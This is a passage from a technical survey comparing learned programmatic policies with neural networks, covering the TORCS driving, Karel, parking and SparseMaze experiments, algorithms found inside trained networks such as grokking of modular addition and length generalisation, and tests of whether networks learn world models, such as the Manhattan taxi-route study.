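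The system first trains a neural network to drive on one track. It then searches for a short program whose actions match the network's. It lets that program drive a lap and records what the network would have done in each situation the program reached. It adds these records to its data and searches again, until the program's reward stops improving.

One program found in this way controls the accelerator. If r is the engine speed on a scale from 0 to 1, and r* is the target, the output is

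3.97 · (r* − r_now) + 0.01 · (sum of r* − r over the last five readings) + 48.79 · (r_before − r_now).

The target r* is 0.44 if the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, on a scale from −1 to 1, and 0.40 otherwise. Suppose the car is on the centre line and the engine speed has held steady at 0.40. The three terms are then 0.159, 0.002 and 0, so the program accelerates gently. If the engine speed has just risen from 0.39 to 0.40, the last term becomes −0.49 and the total falls to about −0.33, so the program eases off. The lower target away from the centre line makes the car slow down.

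This program contains no map of the track and no description of the car's weight or tyres. It reads two of the 29 sensors and never predicts where the car will be. Its constants carry some information about the car, because the search tuned them for that car, but nobody could use them to predict how the car would behave on ice. The program needs no model because it measures each error and corrects it. This resembles the case that Richens and Everitt's theorem excludes, in which one fixed policy is best under every shift.

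Even switching between controllers made little difference to lap times. Programs with a single controller were only 0.04 seconds a lap slower on the easier training track, G-Track-1, and about six seconds slower on the harder one, Aalborg, where a lap took 159 seconds. The restriction to PID controllers mattered much more, because without it twelve hours of searching found no program that could complete a lap.

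### Unfamiliar tracks

The networks were faster than the programs on both training tracks, but they crashed on all four unfamiliar tracks, while the programs finished all four. The programs had learned mainly by imitating a network trained on the same single track, so their greater robustness probably came from limits on what they could copy. Verma and colleagues suggest that a well-designed restriction acts as a regulariser. They also found that the programs drove more conservatively, with a standard deviation in steering commands of 0.13 on G-Track-1, compared with 0.60 for the network.

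The program also coped better with faulty sensors. When its two sensors returned nothing half the time, it drove 1,976 metres on G-Track-1 before crashing, compared with 21 metres for the network. Programs of this size also allow proofs about every possible input. Verma and colleagues proved that if the engine speed has barely changed over six readings, the program's acceleration cannot jump by 0.49 or more. This holds on any track, but it doesn't guarantee that the car stays on the road.

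In a follow-up, *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Verma, Le and colleagues introduced PROPEL. In each round, PROPEL adds a neural network to the current program, improves the combination by reinforcement learning, and then searches for a new program that imitates it. The final driver is a program with no neural network. The researchers trained drivers on each of five tracks and tested them on the other four, with 25 random seeds each. At least half of the programs finished a lap in 10 of the 20 pairings of training and test tracks, compared with only two for the networks.

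This comparison exaggerates the gap, because on two of the five tracks most networks crashed even after being trained on them. Those two tracks account for eight of the 20 pairings. In the other 12, the programs succeeded in five and the networks in two.

The programs also transferred better from hard tracks to easy ones than the reverse. With tracks ranked by how often the networks crashed on them after training, programs from the three hardest always finished on the two easiest, while programs from the two easiest never finished on any of the three hardest. We would expect this if drivers from hard tracks are simply slow enough for easy ones. A driver that had learned how cars and bends work in general should have done better when moved from an easy track to a hard one.

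PROPEL also started from a hand-written controller that never crashed on any of the five tracks, though it took 313 seconds a lap on one of them, compared with 79 for the network. When PROPEL started from a trained network instead, its programs failed on several tracks.

### Networks with less reason to speed

Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, suspected that the programs had succeeded on new tracks because they drove slowly. They tested this by changing the networks' reward. For a car moving forward at speed V, at an angle θ to the track and a distance d from its centre line, the reward at each step is

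V · (β cos θ − |sin θ| − |d|).

Driving faster increases the reward only if the expression in brackets is positive. Suppose the car points 20 degrees away from the track's direction and is 0.3 from the centre line. With the original setting of β = 1, the expression equals 0.94 − 0.34 − 0.30 = 0.30, so driving faster still increases the reward. With β = 0.5, it equals 0.47 − 0.34 − 0.30 = −0.17, so the driver should slow down.

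The table shows lap times in minutes and seconds. The percentages give the share of networks that finished the new track, out of those that had learned the training track.

| Track | Program | Original networks | Networks with β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-Track-1 (training) | 1:01 | 0:54 | 1:17 |
| G-Track-2 | 1:40 | crashed at 1,608 m | 1:48 (76%) |
| E-Road | 1:51 | crashed at 1,902 m | 1:54 (69%) |
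| Aalborg (training) | 2:38 | 1:49 | 2:24 |
| Alpine-2 | 3:16 | crashed at 1,688 m | 3:13 (100%) |
| Ruudskogen | 3:19 | crashed at 3,232 m | 2:46 (100%) |

So networks can drive on unfamiliar tracks without any change to how they represent the policy. But training was unreliable. Only 13 of 30 networks learned G-Track-1 and only 4 of 15 learned Aalborg, so the two perfect scores come from four networks. The figures for the original networks come from the 2018 experiment, so differences in training other than β may have contributed.

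Speed doesn't fully explain the programs' success either. On G-Track-1 the program was only 13 per cent slower than the original network and still finished both new tracks. The cautious networks were over 40 per cent slower, and some crashed. The program's smoother steering may account for part of this difference.

Rajabpour and colleagues conjecture that the programs, too, would fail on new tracks if the search found faster ones. The 2019 experiment offers some support. PROPEL could also produce decision trees, which choose actions through a series of yes-or-no tests. These were faster than the PID programs on all five training tracks but generalised less well, though still better than the networks. The trees also differ from the PID programs in form, so this evidence is only suggestive.

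### Larger grids in Karel

Karel is a simple grid world in which a robot moves between walls and picks up or puts down markers. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) built LEAPS, a system that writes Karel programs with loops and conditions. LEAPS first learns to represent random programs as points in a space where programs close to each other tend to behave alike. It then searches that space for the program that earns the most reward on a task.

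Trivedi and colleagues give a hand-written program for getting a robot through a maze to a marker. At each step, the robot turns right if the square on its right is clear; otherwise, it turns left until the square ahead is clear. It then moves forward, and repeats this until it reaches the marker. Because the robot follows the right-hand wall, the program can get it through a large maze as well as a small one without storing a map.

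Trivedi and colleagues trained on grids of 8×8 or 12×12 squares and tested on grids of 100×100. LEAPS kept its perfect scores in the maze and on a staircase. Their main neural policy took the whole grid as input and could not accept a larger one, so they retrained it from scratch on the large grids. Its scores of zero there therefore show a failure to learn rather than to generalise. A convolutional network that could accept grids of any size did fail to generalise. A third network, an LSTM, received the same local information as the programs but often failed even on the small grids.

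Rajabpour and colleagues used a simpler network without the LSTM's memory. They gave it four yes-or-no facts (whether the squares ahead, left and right are clear, and whether there is a marker here) and the robot's last action. The last action matters because a robot going up a staircase can have the same surroundings as one going down. Each cell in the table gives the average score on the small grids, then on the 100×100 grids.

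| Policy | Staircase | Maze | TopOff | FourCorner | Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS program | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.21 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.00 |
| Convolutional network, whole grid | 1.00, −0.20 | 0.97, 0.01 | 0.28, 0.01 | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.46, 0.02 |
| LSTM, local facts | 0.13, 0.00 | 1.00, 0.04 | 0.63, 0.15 | 0.36, 0.37 | 0.32, 0.02 |
| Simple network, local facts and last action | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.59, 0.04 |

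The simple network matched or beat the programs on every task. To achieve this, Rajabpour and colleagues tried 216 combinations of training settings, but they chose among them by performance during training, so they did not tune the network to the large grids. They also allowed it up to 100,000 steps in the large maze, ten for every square, so a perfect score there shows only that it reached the goal, possibly by a long route.

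The small number of possible inputs helps to explain this result. Four yes-or-no facts and five possible last actions give 16 × 5 = 80 combinations, plus 16 for the first step, when there is no last action. A network trained from every starting position on a small grid has probably encountered nearly all the combinations that a large grid can produce. For this network, a larger grid mostly shifts how often each combination appears, although a person looking at the whole grid would call it out of distribution. The LSTM received the same facts, but its memory depends on everything that has happened so far, and a longer episode can put that memory into an unfamiliar state. This may be why it failed in the large maze after learning the small one perfectly.

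The restricted view, which the designers built into the programming language, also explains much of the programs' success. A policy that receives only these facts cannot represent the whole grid, so its success does not require a model of the grid. Rajabpour and colleagues suggest that the restriction helps by removing features that happened to correlate with good actions during training. In TORCS, by contrast, the program search itself found a rule that uses only two of the 29 sensors. This is a fair argument for programs, since nobody has to choose the inputs in advance, but the search produces a simpler policy that contains no model of the environment.

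LEAPS also learned shortcuts. In TopOff, the robot must add a marker to every marked square in the bottom row. The small grids had three marked squares on average, and the best program LEAPS found added a marker three times, which is often the correct number on a small grid but almost never on a large one. In Harvester, where the robot must collect markers from the entire grid, LEAPS produced a fixed list of actions with no loop.

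The simple network also failed on the large Harvester grid. Part of the reason may be that Rajabpour and colleagues stopped each attempt after 10,000 steps. If there is a marker on each of the roughly 9,600 squares inside the walls, and each marker takes one step to reach and one to pick up, even a perfect robot could collect only about half of them. But the limit alone can't explain a score as low as 0.04.

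In a separate test, Trivedi and colleagues kept the grids small but withheld some arrangements of markers during training. In TopOff, LEAPS scored 0.67 when only 5 per cent of the 512 possible arrangements were available for training, compared with 0.81 when all of them were. The whole-grid network's score fell from 0.32 to 0.13 and the LSTM's from 0.63 to 0.26. In Harvester, however, LEAPS fell from 0.45 to 0.01. Rajabpour and colleagues did not repeat this test, so it is unclear how their simpler network would have done.

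### Leaving a parking space

The parking experiment is a better case for programs. Inala, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies that Inductively Generalize*, trained policies to drive a car out from between two stationary cars. The car can leave a wide gap in one manoeuvre but has to go forwards and backwards several times to leave a narrow one. The gaps were narrower in testing than in training, so a good policy had to repeat familiar movements more times.

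Their policies are state machines, which have a few modes, each with its own action, and conditions for switching between them. In one learned example:

- The car drives forwards and to the left until it is within 0.31 of the car in front.
- It drives backwards and to the right until it is within 0.33 of the car behind, then returns to the previous mode.
- Once it has moved far enough sideways to clear the space, it drives forwards and to the right until it is parallel to the lane.

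The policy has the car alternate between the two movements until it can get out, without fixing the number of repetitions. It can therefore handle gaps that need two repetitions or ten, as long as the car has room to make some progress each time.

Inala and colleagues say that this class of policies contains a "right" policy for all the environments, and that a learner can find it from limited data. This resembles the claim about recovering the true model, but the learner recovers a way to act. The policy doesn't include the equations that determine how the car moves, although the training method used those equations, which its designers supplied, to work out good action sequences for the state machine to imitate.

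Rajabpour and colleagues repeated the comparison with 30 state machines and 15 neural networks, testing each on 100 starting positions. Training gaps were between 12 and 13.5 units wide, and test gaps were between 11 and 12.

| Measure | State machines | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training positions solved | 26% | 86% |
| Test positions solved | 16% | 18% |
| Policies that solved all 100 training positions | 2 of 30 | 6 of 15 |
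| Policies that solved all 100 test positions | 2 of 30 | 0 of 15 |

The networks learned the training task far more often and solved slightly more test positions on average. But both state machines that mastered the training task also solved every test position, while none of the six networks that mastered it did. If both kinds of policy were equally likely to pass the full test after mastering the training task, the chance that the two that passed would both be state machines is 1 in 28. This is weak evidence because there were so few policies, but it fits the view that a state machine that learns the repeated movement can continue it for longer.

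Rajabpour and colleagues searched for a neural policy that reliably handled the narrower gaps but did not find one. They point out that the task doesn't strictly need a loop inside the policy. As in Karel, the simulator calls the policy again at every step, so a policy that receives its last action as an input can keep repeating a movement. Since a network could represent such a policy, the difficulty seems to lie in finding it through training.

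Inala and colleagues used state machines with at most four modes, and they note that the number of possible structures grows exponentially with the number of modes. In *Program Machine Policy*, Lin, Lee and colleagues (2023) add that state machines struggle to learn diverse and complex behaviours, and that methods like LEAPS had been limited to tasks that take few steps.

### Mazes that require a queue

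Rajabpour and colleagues still expect programs to generalise better than neural networks on some tasks. They argue that existing benchmarks are too easy to show this advantage, and that new ones should require data structures that are hard for networks to learn, such as a stack (a list that returns the newest item first) or a queue (which returns the oldest first).

Their example is SparseMaze, a grid with wider corridors and fewer walls, where following the right-hand wall no longer works well. To find a way through, a robot that senses only the adjacent squares has to remember where it has been. They trained 30 networks with a GRU, a type of memory similar to an LSTM. For the programs they used FunSearch, which has a language model repeatedly write and improve code and keeps the versions that score well. Both methods trained on 20×20 mazes.

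After 21 rounds, FunSearch produced breadth-first search, a standard algorithm that explores squares in order of their distance from the start and so finds a shortest route to each one. The program scored 1.00 on both the 20×20 and the 100×100 mazes. The networks averaged 0.09 and 0.11, so they had barely learned the small mazes and had little to transfer to the large ones.

The comparison was unequal. The program could read the position of every wall and the goal, and it planned the whole route before the robot moved, whereas the GRU networks were meant to work from local facts and the last action. FunSearch ran only once, and breadth-first search was almost certainly in its language model's training data.

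SparseMaze is also the only task here where the successful program uses an accurate model of its environment, and the program received that model as an input. So the result shows that a program can use a map of any size, but not that program search can recover one from experience. A fairer test would give the programs and the networks the same map, or limit both to the squares next to the robot.

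## Algorithms found inside trained neural networks

In *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Zach Furman argues that deep learning succeeds because training a network searches efficiently for simple programs that explain the data. If he is right, any advantage learned programs have over neural networks would have to come from a better language, a better search or a stricter check on the result, not merely from being programs.

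Furman uses "program" to mean a computation built from simple pieces that each take only a few inputs. The layers of an untrained network are like a blank grid of logic components, which training configures into a particular circuit.

His direct evidence comes from looking inside networks. In InceptionV1, which classifies photographs, researchers found a neuron that responds to dog heads and traced its strongest connections back to detectors for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The same simple detectors feed into many categories, much as a program reuses subroutines.

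He also gives indirect evidence that networks prefer simple programs. An image classifier that generalises well from correct labels can also memorise the same pictures with random labels, so its size can't explain why it generalises. A preference for simple programs would explain both results, since random labels have no description shorter than a list of them, but so would other kinds of preference for regular functions.

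Even if networks learn programs, those programs may not match the true model. A cow detector built from reusable detectors for horns, hides and grass still fails to recognise cows on a beach, because it relies on the grass.

### Gaps and objections

Furman admits that researchers have fully reverse-engineered very few networks. He compares the rest to the chip in an old Atari games console. Researchers who studied that chip with the methods of neuroscience failed to find the logic of the games it was running. The comparison is a fair warning that failing to find a program doesn't prove there isn't one. This argument also makes his hypothesis hard to refute, because any network that looks like a mess might contain a program that nobody can read yet.

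He also says that nobody has defined what a program is in a space of continuous weights. One can change the weights smoothly from implementing one program to implementing another, with no clear point where the first program ends. He adds that nobody knows how gradient descent, which only follows the local slope of the error, could find simple programs when exhaustive search takes exponential time.

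The essay's comment thread contains a strong example of gradient descent failing to find a short program. Each input has 100 bits, and the answer is whether an odd number of 10 particular bits are 1. The program is a single line, but there are about 17 trillion ways to choose the 10 bits. A guess with nine of them right does no better than chance on random inputs, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow. A commenter notes that networks can learn such rules, but the number of steps grows roughly as n^k for k relevant bits out of n. An ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations would find the 10 bits from a few hundred examples.

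Furman accepts this and adds a harder case. Some short programs produce output that no fast method can tell apart from random numbers, and modern cryptography relies on them. Training is a fast method, so it can't learn them. Training must therefore weight programs differently from Solomonoff's prior, which favours short programs whether or not training can find them.

Another commenter suggests that networks are biased towards simple functions, and that talk of programs is unnecessary because a lookup table and an algorithm that give the same outputs generalise equally well. Furman replies that the two still respond differently to further training, because gradient descent acts on the network's actual weights. The commenter also observes that architecture and training on altered copies of the data both affect generalisation, which we would not expect if the preference for simplicity were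 universal.

A commenter who did a doctorate in a program synthesis lab first read the essay as claiming only that programs are a fancy kind of curve. Furman answered that methods such as polynomial regression search a narrow space chosen to suit the problem, while deep learning searches a space that can express almost any efficient computation. The commenter then asked for a single paper on program synthesis that didn't choose its representation to suit the problem. That question matters for the comparison with networks because the systems in the published experiments relied heavily on languages suited to their problems. After Furman restated his thesis, the commenter found it almost too obvious to need an argument and asked what else a network could be doing. Furman replied that researchers still have no consensus.

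### Grokking

The best-understood example of a learned algorithm comes from arithmetic with remainders. Clocks use addition modulo 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small Transformers to complete tables of such operations modulo 97. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the input didn't show that 5 comes after 4. They trained each network on a random part of a table and tested it on the rest.

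Trained on half of the division table, the network got nearly all of those entries right within 1,000 steps. It did little better than chance on the other half until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to get those entries right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation "grokking".

The researchers deliberately made this run extreme by leaving out weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero during training. In tests on another operation, weight decay more than halved the number of examples needed compared with most alternatives. The network failed to generalise on some operations. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it had not generalised by the step limit, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. This formula is very short in ordinary notation, but that did not make it easy for a Transformer to find.

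Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what a network of this kind had learned. They trained a one-layer Transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network places each number n on a circle at the angle 2πkn/113, where the whole number k sets how many times the numbers wind round the circle. It then adds the angles with identities such as

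cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y.

Finally, it scores each possible answer c using a sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over several values of k. The cosine equals 1 for the right answer for every k.

A smaller modulus makes this easy to check by hand. One example is 3 + 5 modulo 7, where the right answer is 1, with k = 1, 2 and 3.

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
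| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 or 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 3 or 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 4 or 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

With k = 1 alone, the answers 0 and 2 score fairly close to the right answer. Adding the other two circles cancels their scores.

The network for modulus 113 needs only five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On any one of them, some wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. With k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. But if all five circles count equally, that wrong answer totals about 1.4 and the right one totals 5.

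Nanda and colleagues tested this account by altering the network, which gives much stronger evidence than finding that some weights resemble a sine wave. Removing the five key frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies slightly improved it. When they replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosines, the error on hidden pairs fell by about four fifths.

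They also followed the algorithm through training. The network first memorised its examples. The circles then grew gradually while accuracy on hidden pairs was still poor, and accuracy improved suddenly when weight decay removed the memorised answers. For much of training, the network contained part of a lookup table and part of an algorithm. This contradicts the assumption in Ash3nBlue's thread that a network has learned either the exact algorithm or a shortcut.

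The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the usual explanation of grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and one that generalises, which differ in how efficient they are under weight decay. Nanda and colleagues found no grokking without weight decay or some other regularisation. But the extreme run of Power and colleagues eventually generalised without weight decay, so weight decay can't be the whole explanation. Noise from training on small batches may have had a similar effect in that run.

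Delayed generalisation does not by itself show that a network has found an algorithm. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced it on tasks involving images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it even in linear regression, which can learn only a weighted sum of its inputs.

### What the network recovered

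The hidden pairs were a random sample from the same table as the training pairs, and each number appeared in dozens of training pairs. Success on the hidden pairs is therefore ordinary generalisation within the training distribution, and is not evidence about inputs outside its support. The network cannot even represent 200 + 5 as an input, because it has input symbols only for the numbers from 0 to 112.

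One advantage of a finite table is that researchers can check every entry. A network that gets all 12,769 sums right has recovered the true model's input-output behaviour, and showing this takes no proof about infinitely many inputs.

If the true model is a line of code that adds two numbers and takes the remainder, the network has not recovered its structure. Changing the modulus from 113 to 114 in that code requires editing one number. Making the same change in the network would require moving every symbol on every circle, because the modulus determines their positions.

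Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks can also recover this function in more than one way. They trained networks on addition modulo 59. A standard Transformer learned roughly the method described above, which they call the Clock. A version with fixed attention, which made it hard for the network to multiply two inputs, learned a method they call the Pizza.

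The Pizza method finds the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line. This requires absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily, instead of multiplication. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the two methods score an answer c as follows:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

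Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

For some pairs, the extra factor reduces the gap between the Pizza's score for the right answer and its scores for the others. With modulus 7 and the same three circles, both 4 + 4 and 3 + 5 give 1. The Clock gives the right answer a score of 3 in both cases and every other answer −0.5. The Pizza gives the same scores for 4 + 4, but for 3 + 5 the right answer gets 1.75 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 0.22. When two numbers are on opposite sides of a circle, their midpoint is at the centre, which lies on every line, so that circle gives no information about which answer is right.

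Zhong and colleagues tested for this weakness by keeping only one circle in the Pizza network. Its accuracy fell to 32.8 per cent, and it failed completely at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, the Pizza network's accuracy recovered to 91.4 per cent, while the Clock network's was 100 per cent. The Pizza formula also accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the Pizza network's scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

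Whether these count as two algorithms depends on how abstractly they are described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) presents both as versions of an approximate Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by combining several partial clues about it. So even a complete account of the weights leaves some room for disagreement about which program a network has learned. The distinction doesn't matter for inputs from the table, since both methods give the right answers.

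### Longer inputs than in training

Inputs longer than any seen in training are a stricter test, because a network cannot handle them by looking up training examples. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, trained 20,910 networks on 15 tasks and tested them on sequences of unseen length.

The Chomsky hierarchy ranks tasks by the memory they require. A machine with a fixed amount of memory can find the remainder of a long sum, since it only has to keep the remainder so far. Reversing a string requires a stack, because the last symbol has to come out first. Delétang and colleagues class binary addition among the tasks that require a tape the machine can read and write at any point.

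The hierarchy predicted fairly well which networks would generalise. Simple recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time into a fixed-size memory, failed on everything above the lowest level, as did Transformers. LSTMs could also handle tasks that require counting. Only networks with a built-in stack or tape generalised on the higher levels. More training data didn't help the others, even when they fitted it perfectly. Delétang and colleagues scored each design by the best of 10 runs, so unlucky random seeds are unlikely to explain the failures.

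The designers gave the successful networks the kind of memory that the solution needed, an advantage much like that of a synthesiser with a well-chosen DSL. The Transformers also had to answer without writing out any intermediate steps.

*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) explained how a Transformer can succeed on training lengths without following the obvious step-by-step algorithm. An automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. To decide whether a string has an odd number of 1s, it switches between two states whenever it reads a 1, so a string of 1,000 symbols takes 1,000 steps. A Transformer has far fewer layers, but it doesn't need to take the steps in order. It can combine the effects of neighbouring symbols in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, covering 1,000 symbols in 10 rounds. For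 this task it can also count all the 1s at once and then decide whether the total is odd.

Liu, Ash and colleagues proved that such constructions exist for every finite automaton, and found that ordinary training produces networks that work in few layers. They call these solutions shortcuts because they save steps, and the solutions can be exactly correct on the lengths they cover. But the learned versions were brittle when the inputs changed. With the counting method, for example, a network trained on strings with at most 20 ones gets no training on whether 21 is odd, so its training doesn't determine its answer for a string with 21 ones.

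### Short programs for a Transformer

Transformers generalise to longer inputs on some tasks. To predict which ones, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms Can Transformers Learn?*, used a version of RASP, a small programming language whose operations a Transformer can easily perform. They conjectured that a Transformer tends to generalise to longer inputs if a short program in this language solves the task at every length.

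Their experiments fitted this well. Transformers trained to sort, or to find the most common symbol, could also do so on inputs longer than those in training. They could copy longer strings too, but only if no symbol appeared twice. A Transformer can find its place in a string by looking up the symbol it has just written, but a repeated symbol makes the place ambiguous.

The network could not add numbers longer than those in training when sums were written in the usual format, because the first digit of the answer can depend on every digit after it. The sum 4,999 + 5,000 starts with a 9, but 4,999 + 5,001 starts with a 1. When Zhou and colleagues had the network write the last digit first and marked the positions of the digits, each step became simple and local, and the network could add longer numbers. This is good evidence that networks tend to learn short programs, if we measure length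 in a language suited to the architecture.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) report in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* that Huang and colleagues (2025) later proved a version of the conjecture for C-RASP, a related language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. Under an idealised learning procedure, Transformers generalise to every length on exactly the tasks that C-RASP can express. Like Gold's guarantee for identification by enumeration, this result holds only in the limit, so it doesn't specify a training length that is sure to be enough.

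Yang and colleagues assume an ideal learner that sees the correct answer for every string up to length N, knows a limit on the size of the true program, and finds every program within that limit that fits the answers. The learner succeeds if these programs all agree on longer strings. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate how large N must be to guarantee success for C-RASP programs with two layers of counting.

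The proof uses equations whose solutions must be whole numbers. For any such equation, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the counts of its symbols solve the equation. If the equation has no solution, the program rejects every string. If it has one, the learner may have to see the shortest string that encodes a solution before it can distinguish the program from one that rejects everything. A general formula for how long that string could be would let us decide whether each such equation has a solution, and mathematicians proved decades ago that no procedure can do this for all of them.

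For Transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real ones do, Yang and colleagues found a limit that can be calculated, but it grows exponentially with the size of the program. For example, the programs "accept if there is an a" and "accept if there is an a, but fewer than 1,048,576 of them" agree on every string with fewer than a million symbols. The second program is like the one that doubles numbers only up to 8, but with a much later cut-off. Writing that cut-off takes only 21 bits, and each further bit doubles the length at which the two programs first disagree.

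These are worst-case results, and many useful tasks are far easier. For example, a one-layer program that checks whether a string has more a's than b's can be learned from strings up to a length proportional to the square of the program's largest constant. The limits also don't depend on gradient descent, so they would apply even to a synthesiser that searches C-RASP programs perfectly. A hypothesis written as a program can still have a late cut-off.

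Experiments with addition show that the length of the numbers used in training can matter more than the size of the network. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which networks with between 50 million and 3 billion weights trained on 15-digit numbers and could not add 20-digit ones. Networks trained on 30-digit numbers could add 60-digit ones. Longer numbers involve more carries, so rules that work only for short numbers may be less useful during training, although the result doesn't show which rule the networks learned.

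*Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, if several models each perform their own task at a given length, a model that combines their predictions performs the combined task at that length. It does not prove that any of the individual models will work at lengths beyond those in their training.

### Addition inside language models

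Large language models learn arithmetic as part of their general training on text, and researchers disagree about how they do it. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied three models adding numbers below 100. They found that the models represent each number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Position along the line corresponds to the number's size. The models then appear to add using a version of the Clock method.

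Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, which studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, among others. They traced arithmetic to a fairly small set of neurons, many of which follow a simple rule of thumb. For 38 + 26, one neuron might make answers between 60 and 70 more likely and another might do the same for answers that end in 4, so that together they single out 64.

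The two accounts overlap. A neuron that responds most strongly to answers ending in 4 repeats its response every ten numbers, as part of a circle with period 10 would. The accounts differ mainly on whether a single rule for combining angles connects these responses or training produced each one separately.

That difference should affect how well a model adds larger numbers. Suppose a model has learned mostly from small sums and is asked for 538 + 726, which is 1,264. On a circle with period 100, this is the same as 38 + 26. If the model adds angles and has placed both numbers correctly on its circles, the last two digits should still be right, and mistakes should appear mainly in the leading digits, which depend on the straight line. If it uses a collection of heuristics, its results should be patchier. The rule about final digits may still apply, but a rule that favours answers between 60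 and 70 would not help with 1,264, and accuracy would depend on which ranges the training data covered.

Neither mechanism is enough on its own to add arbitrarily long numbers. Models usually split a long number into several tokens, the units of text they process, so they also have to carry from one group of digits to the next. The models in both studies are also small by current standards. A newer model that writes out a long addition step by step only has to add small numbers, for which a helix can give the same answers as a good set of heuristics.

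## Neural networks that predict well without the underlying model

Researchers could check the modular-addition networks against every sum in the table, but most processes have far too many possible inputs for that. Instead, researchers often train a network on sequences of moves through a small world whose rules they know, such as a street map or a board game. The network receives only the moves, not the state that determines which moves are legal, such as a taxi's current intersection or the discs on a board.

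A network that predicts legal moves may not have learned to track the state of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. A move is illegal only if its column is already full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of states, although it keeps no record of the board.

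### Four ways to test for a world model

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read the state from a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a sequence. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about the state, but not that the network uses it. A powerful probe may also do some of the computation itself. If a probe is inaccurate, the network may still store the state in a form that the probe cannot read.

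Researchers test whether the network uses the information by editing its activations to encode a different state. If the predicted moves change to fit the new state, the encoded state affects the predictions. Other mechanisms may also contribute, and the edits cover only the situations the researchers try.

Vafa and colleagues' tests compare sequences of moves and don't require access to the network's activations. If two sequences lead to the same state, the same continuations are legal after both, so the network should accept the same ones. If they lead to different states, some continuation is legal after only one of them, though it may be many moves long. The tests therefore catch errors that checking single moves would miss. They can't identify the cause, because a network with a perfect map would also fail if it tracked its position incorrectly.

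Researchers can also fine-tune the network by training it briefly on a new task whose answers depend only on the state. How it extrapolates from a few examples reveals its inductive bias. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so a bad result may come from the extra training rather than from what the network had learned before.

### Taxi routes in Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained Transformers on routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, each in one of eight compass directions. An average of about two streets lead out of each intersection, so a random direction would be legal roughly a quarter of the time.

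A separate network was trained on each of three sets of routes: shortest routes, routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths (to imitate traffic), and random walks. In all three cases, nearly 100 per cent of the network's preferred next turns were legal. The network trained on shortest routes also found a true shortest route for 97 per cent of new trips.

The other tests gave much worse results. In the table, "same state" measures whether the network accepts the same continuations after two routes that reach the same place and have the same destination. "Different states" is the share of distinguishing continuations that the network recognised. The last four columns give the share of trips completed legally when the researchers replaced some of the network's turns with random legal ones.

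| Training routes | Same state | Different states | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours | 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with traffic | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

The random-walk network's success rate at the 75 per cent level fell to 0.51 when the detours were the legal turns to which the network assigned the lowest probability.

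Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw a map from 6,400 of each network's routes. Their algorithm used real streets where it could and added a false one whenever a route made an illegal turn. Even the random-walk network's map contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. To check whether occasional errors could explain this, they put random wrong directions into correct routes at the network's error rate. This map was much closer to the real one, and they concluded that the network was far from recovering the street map.

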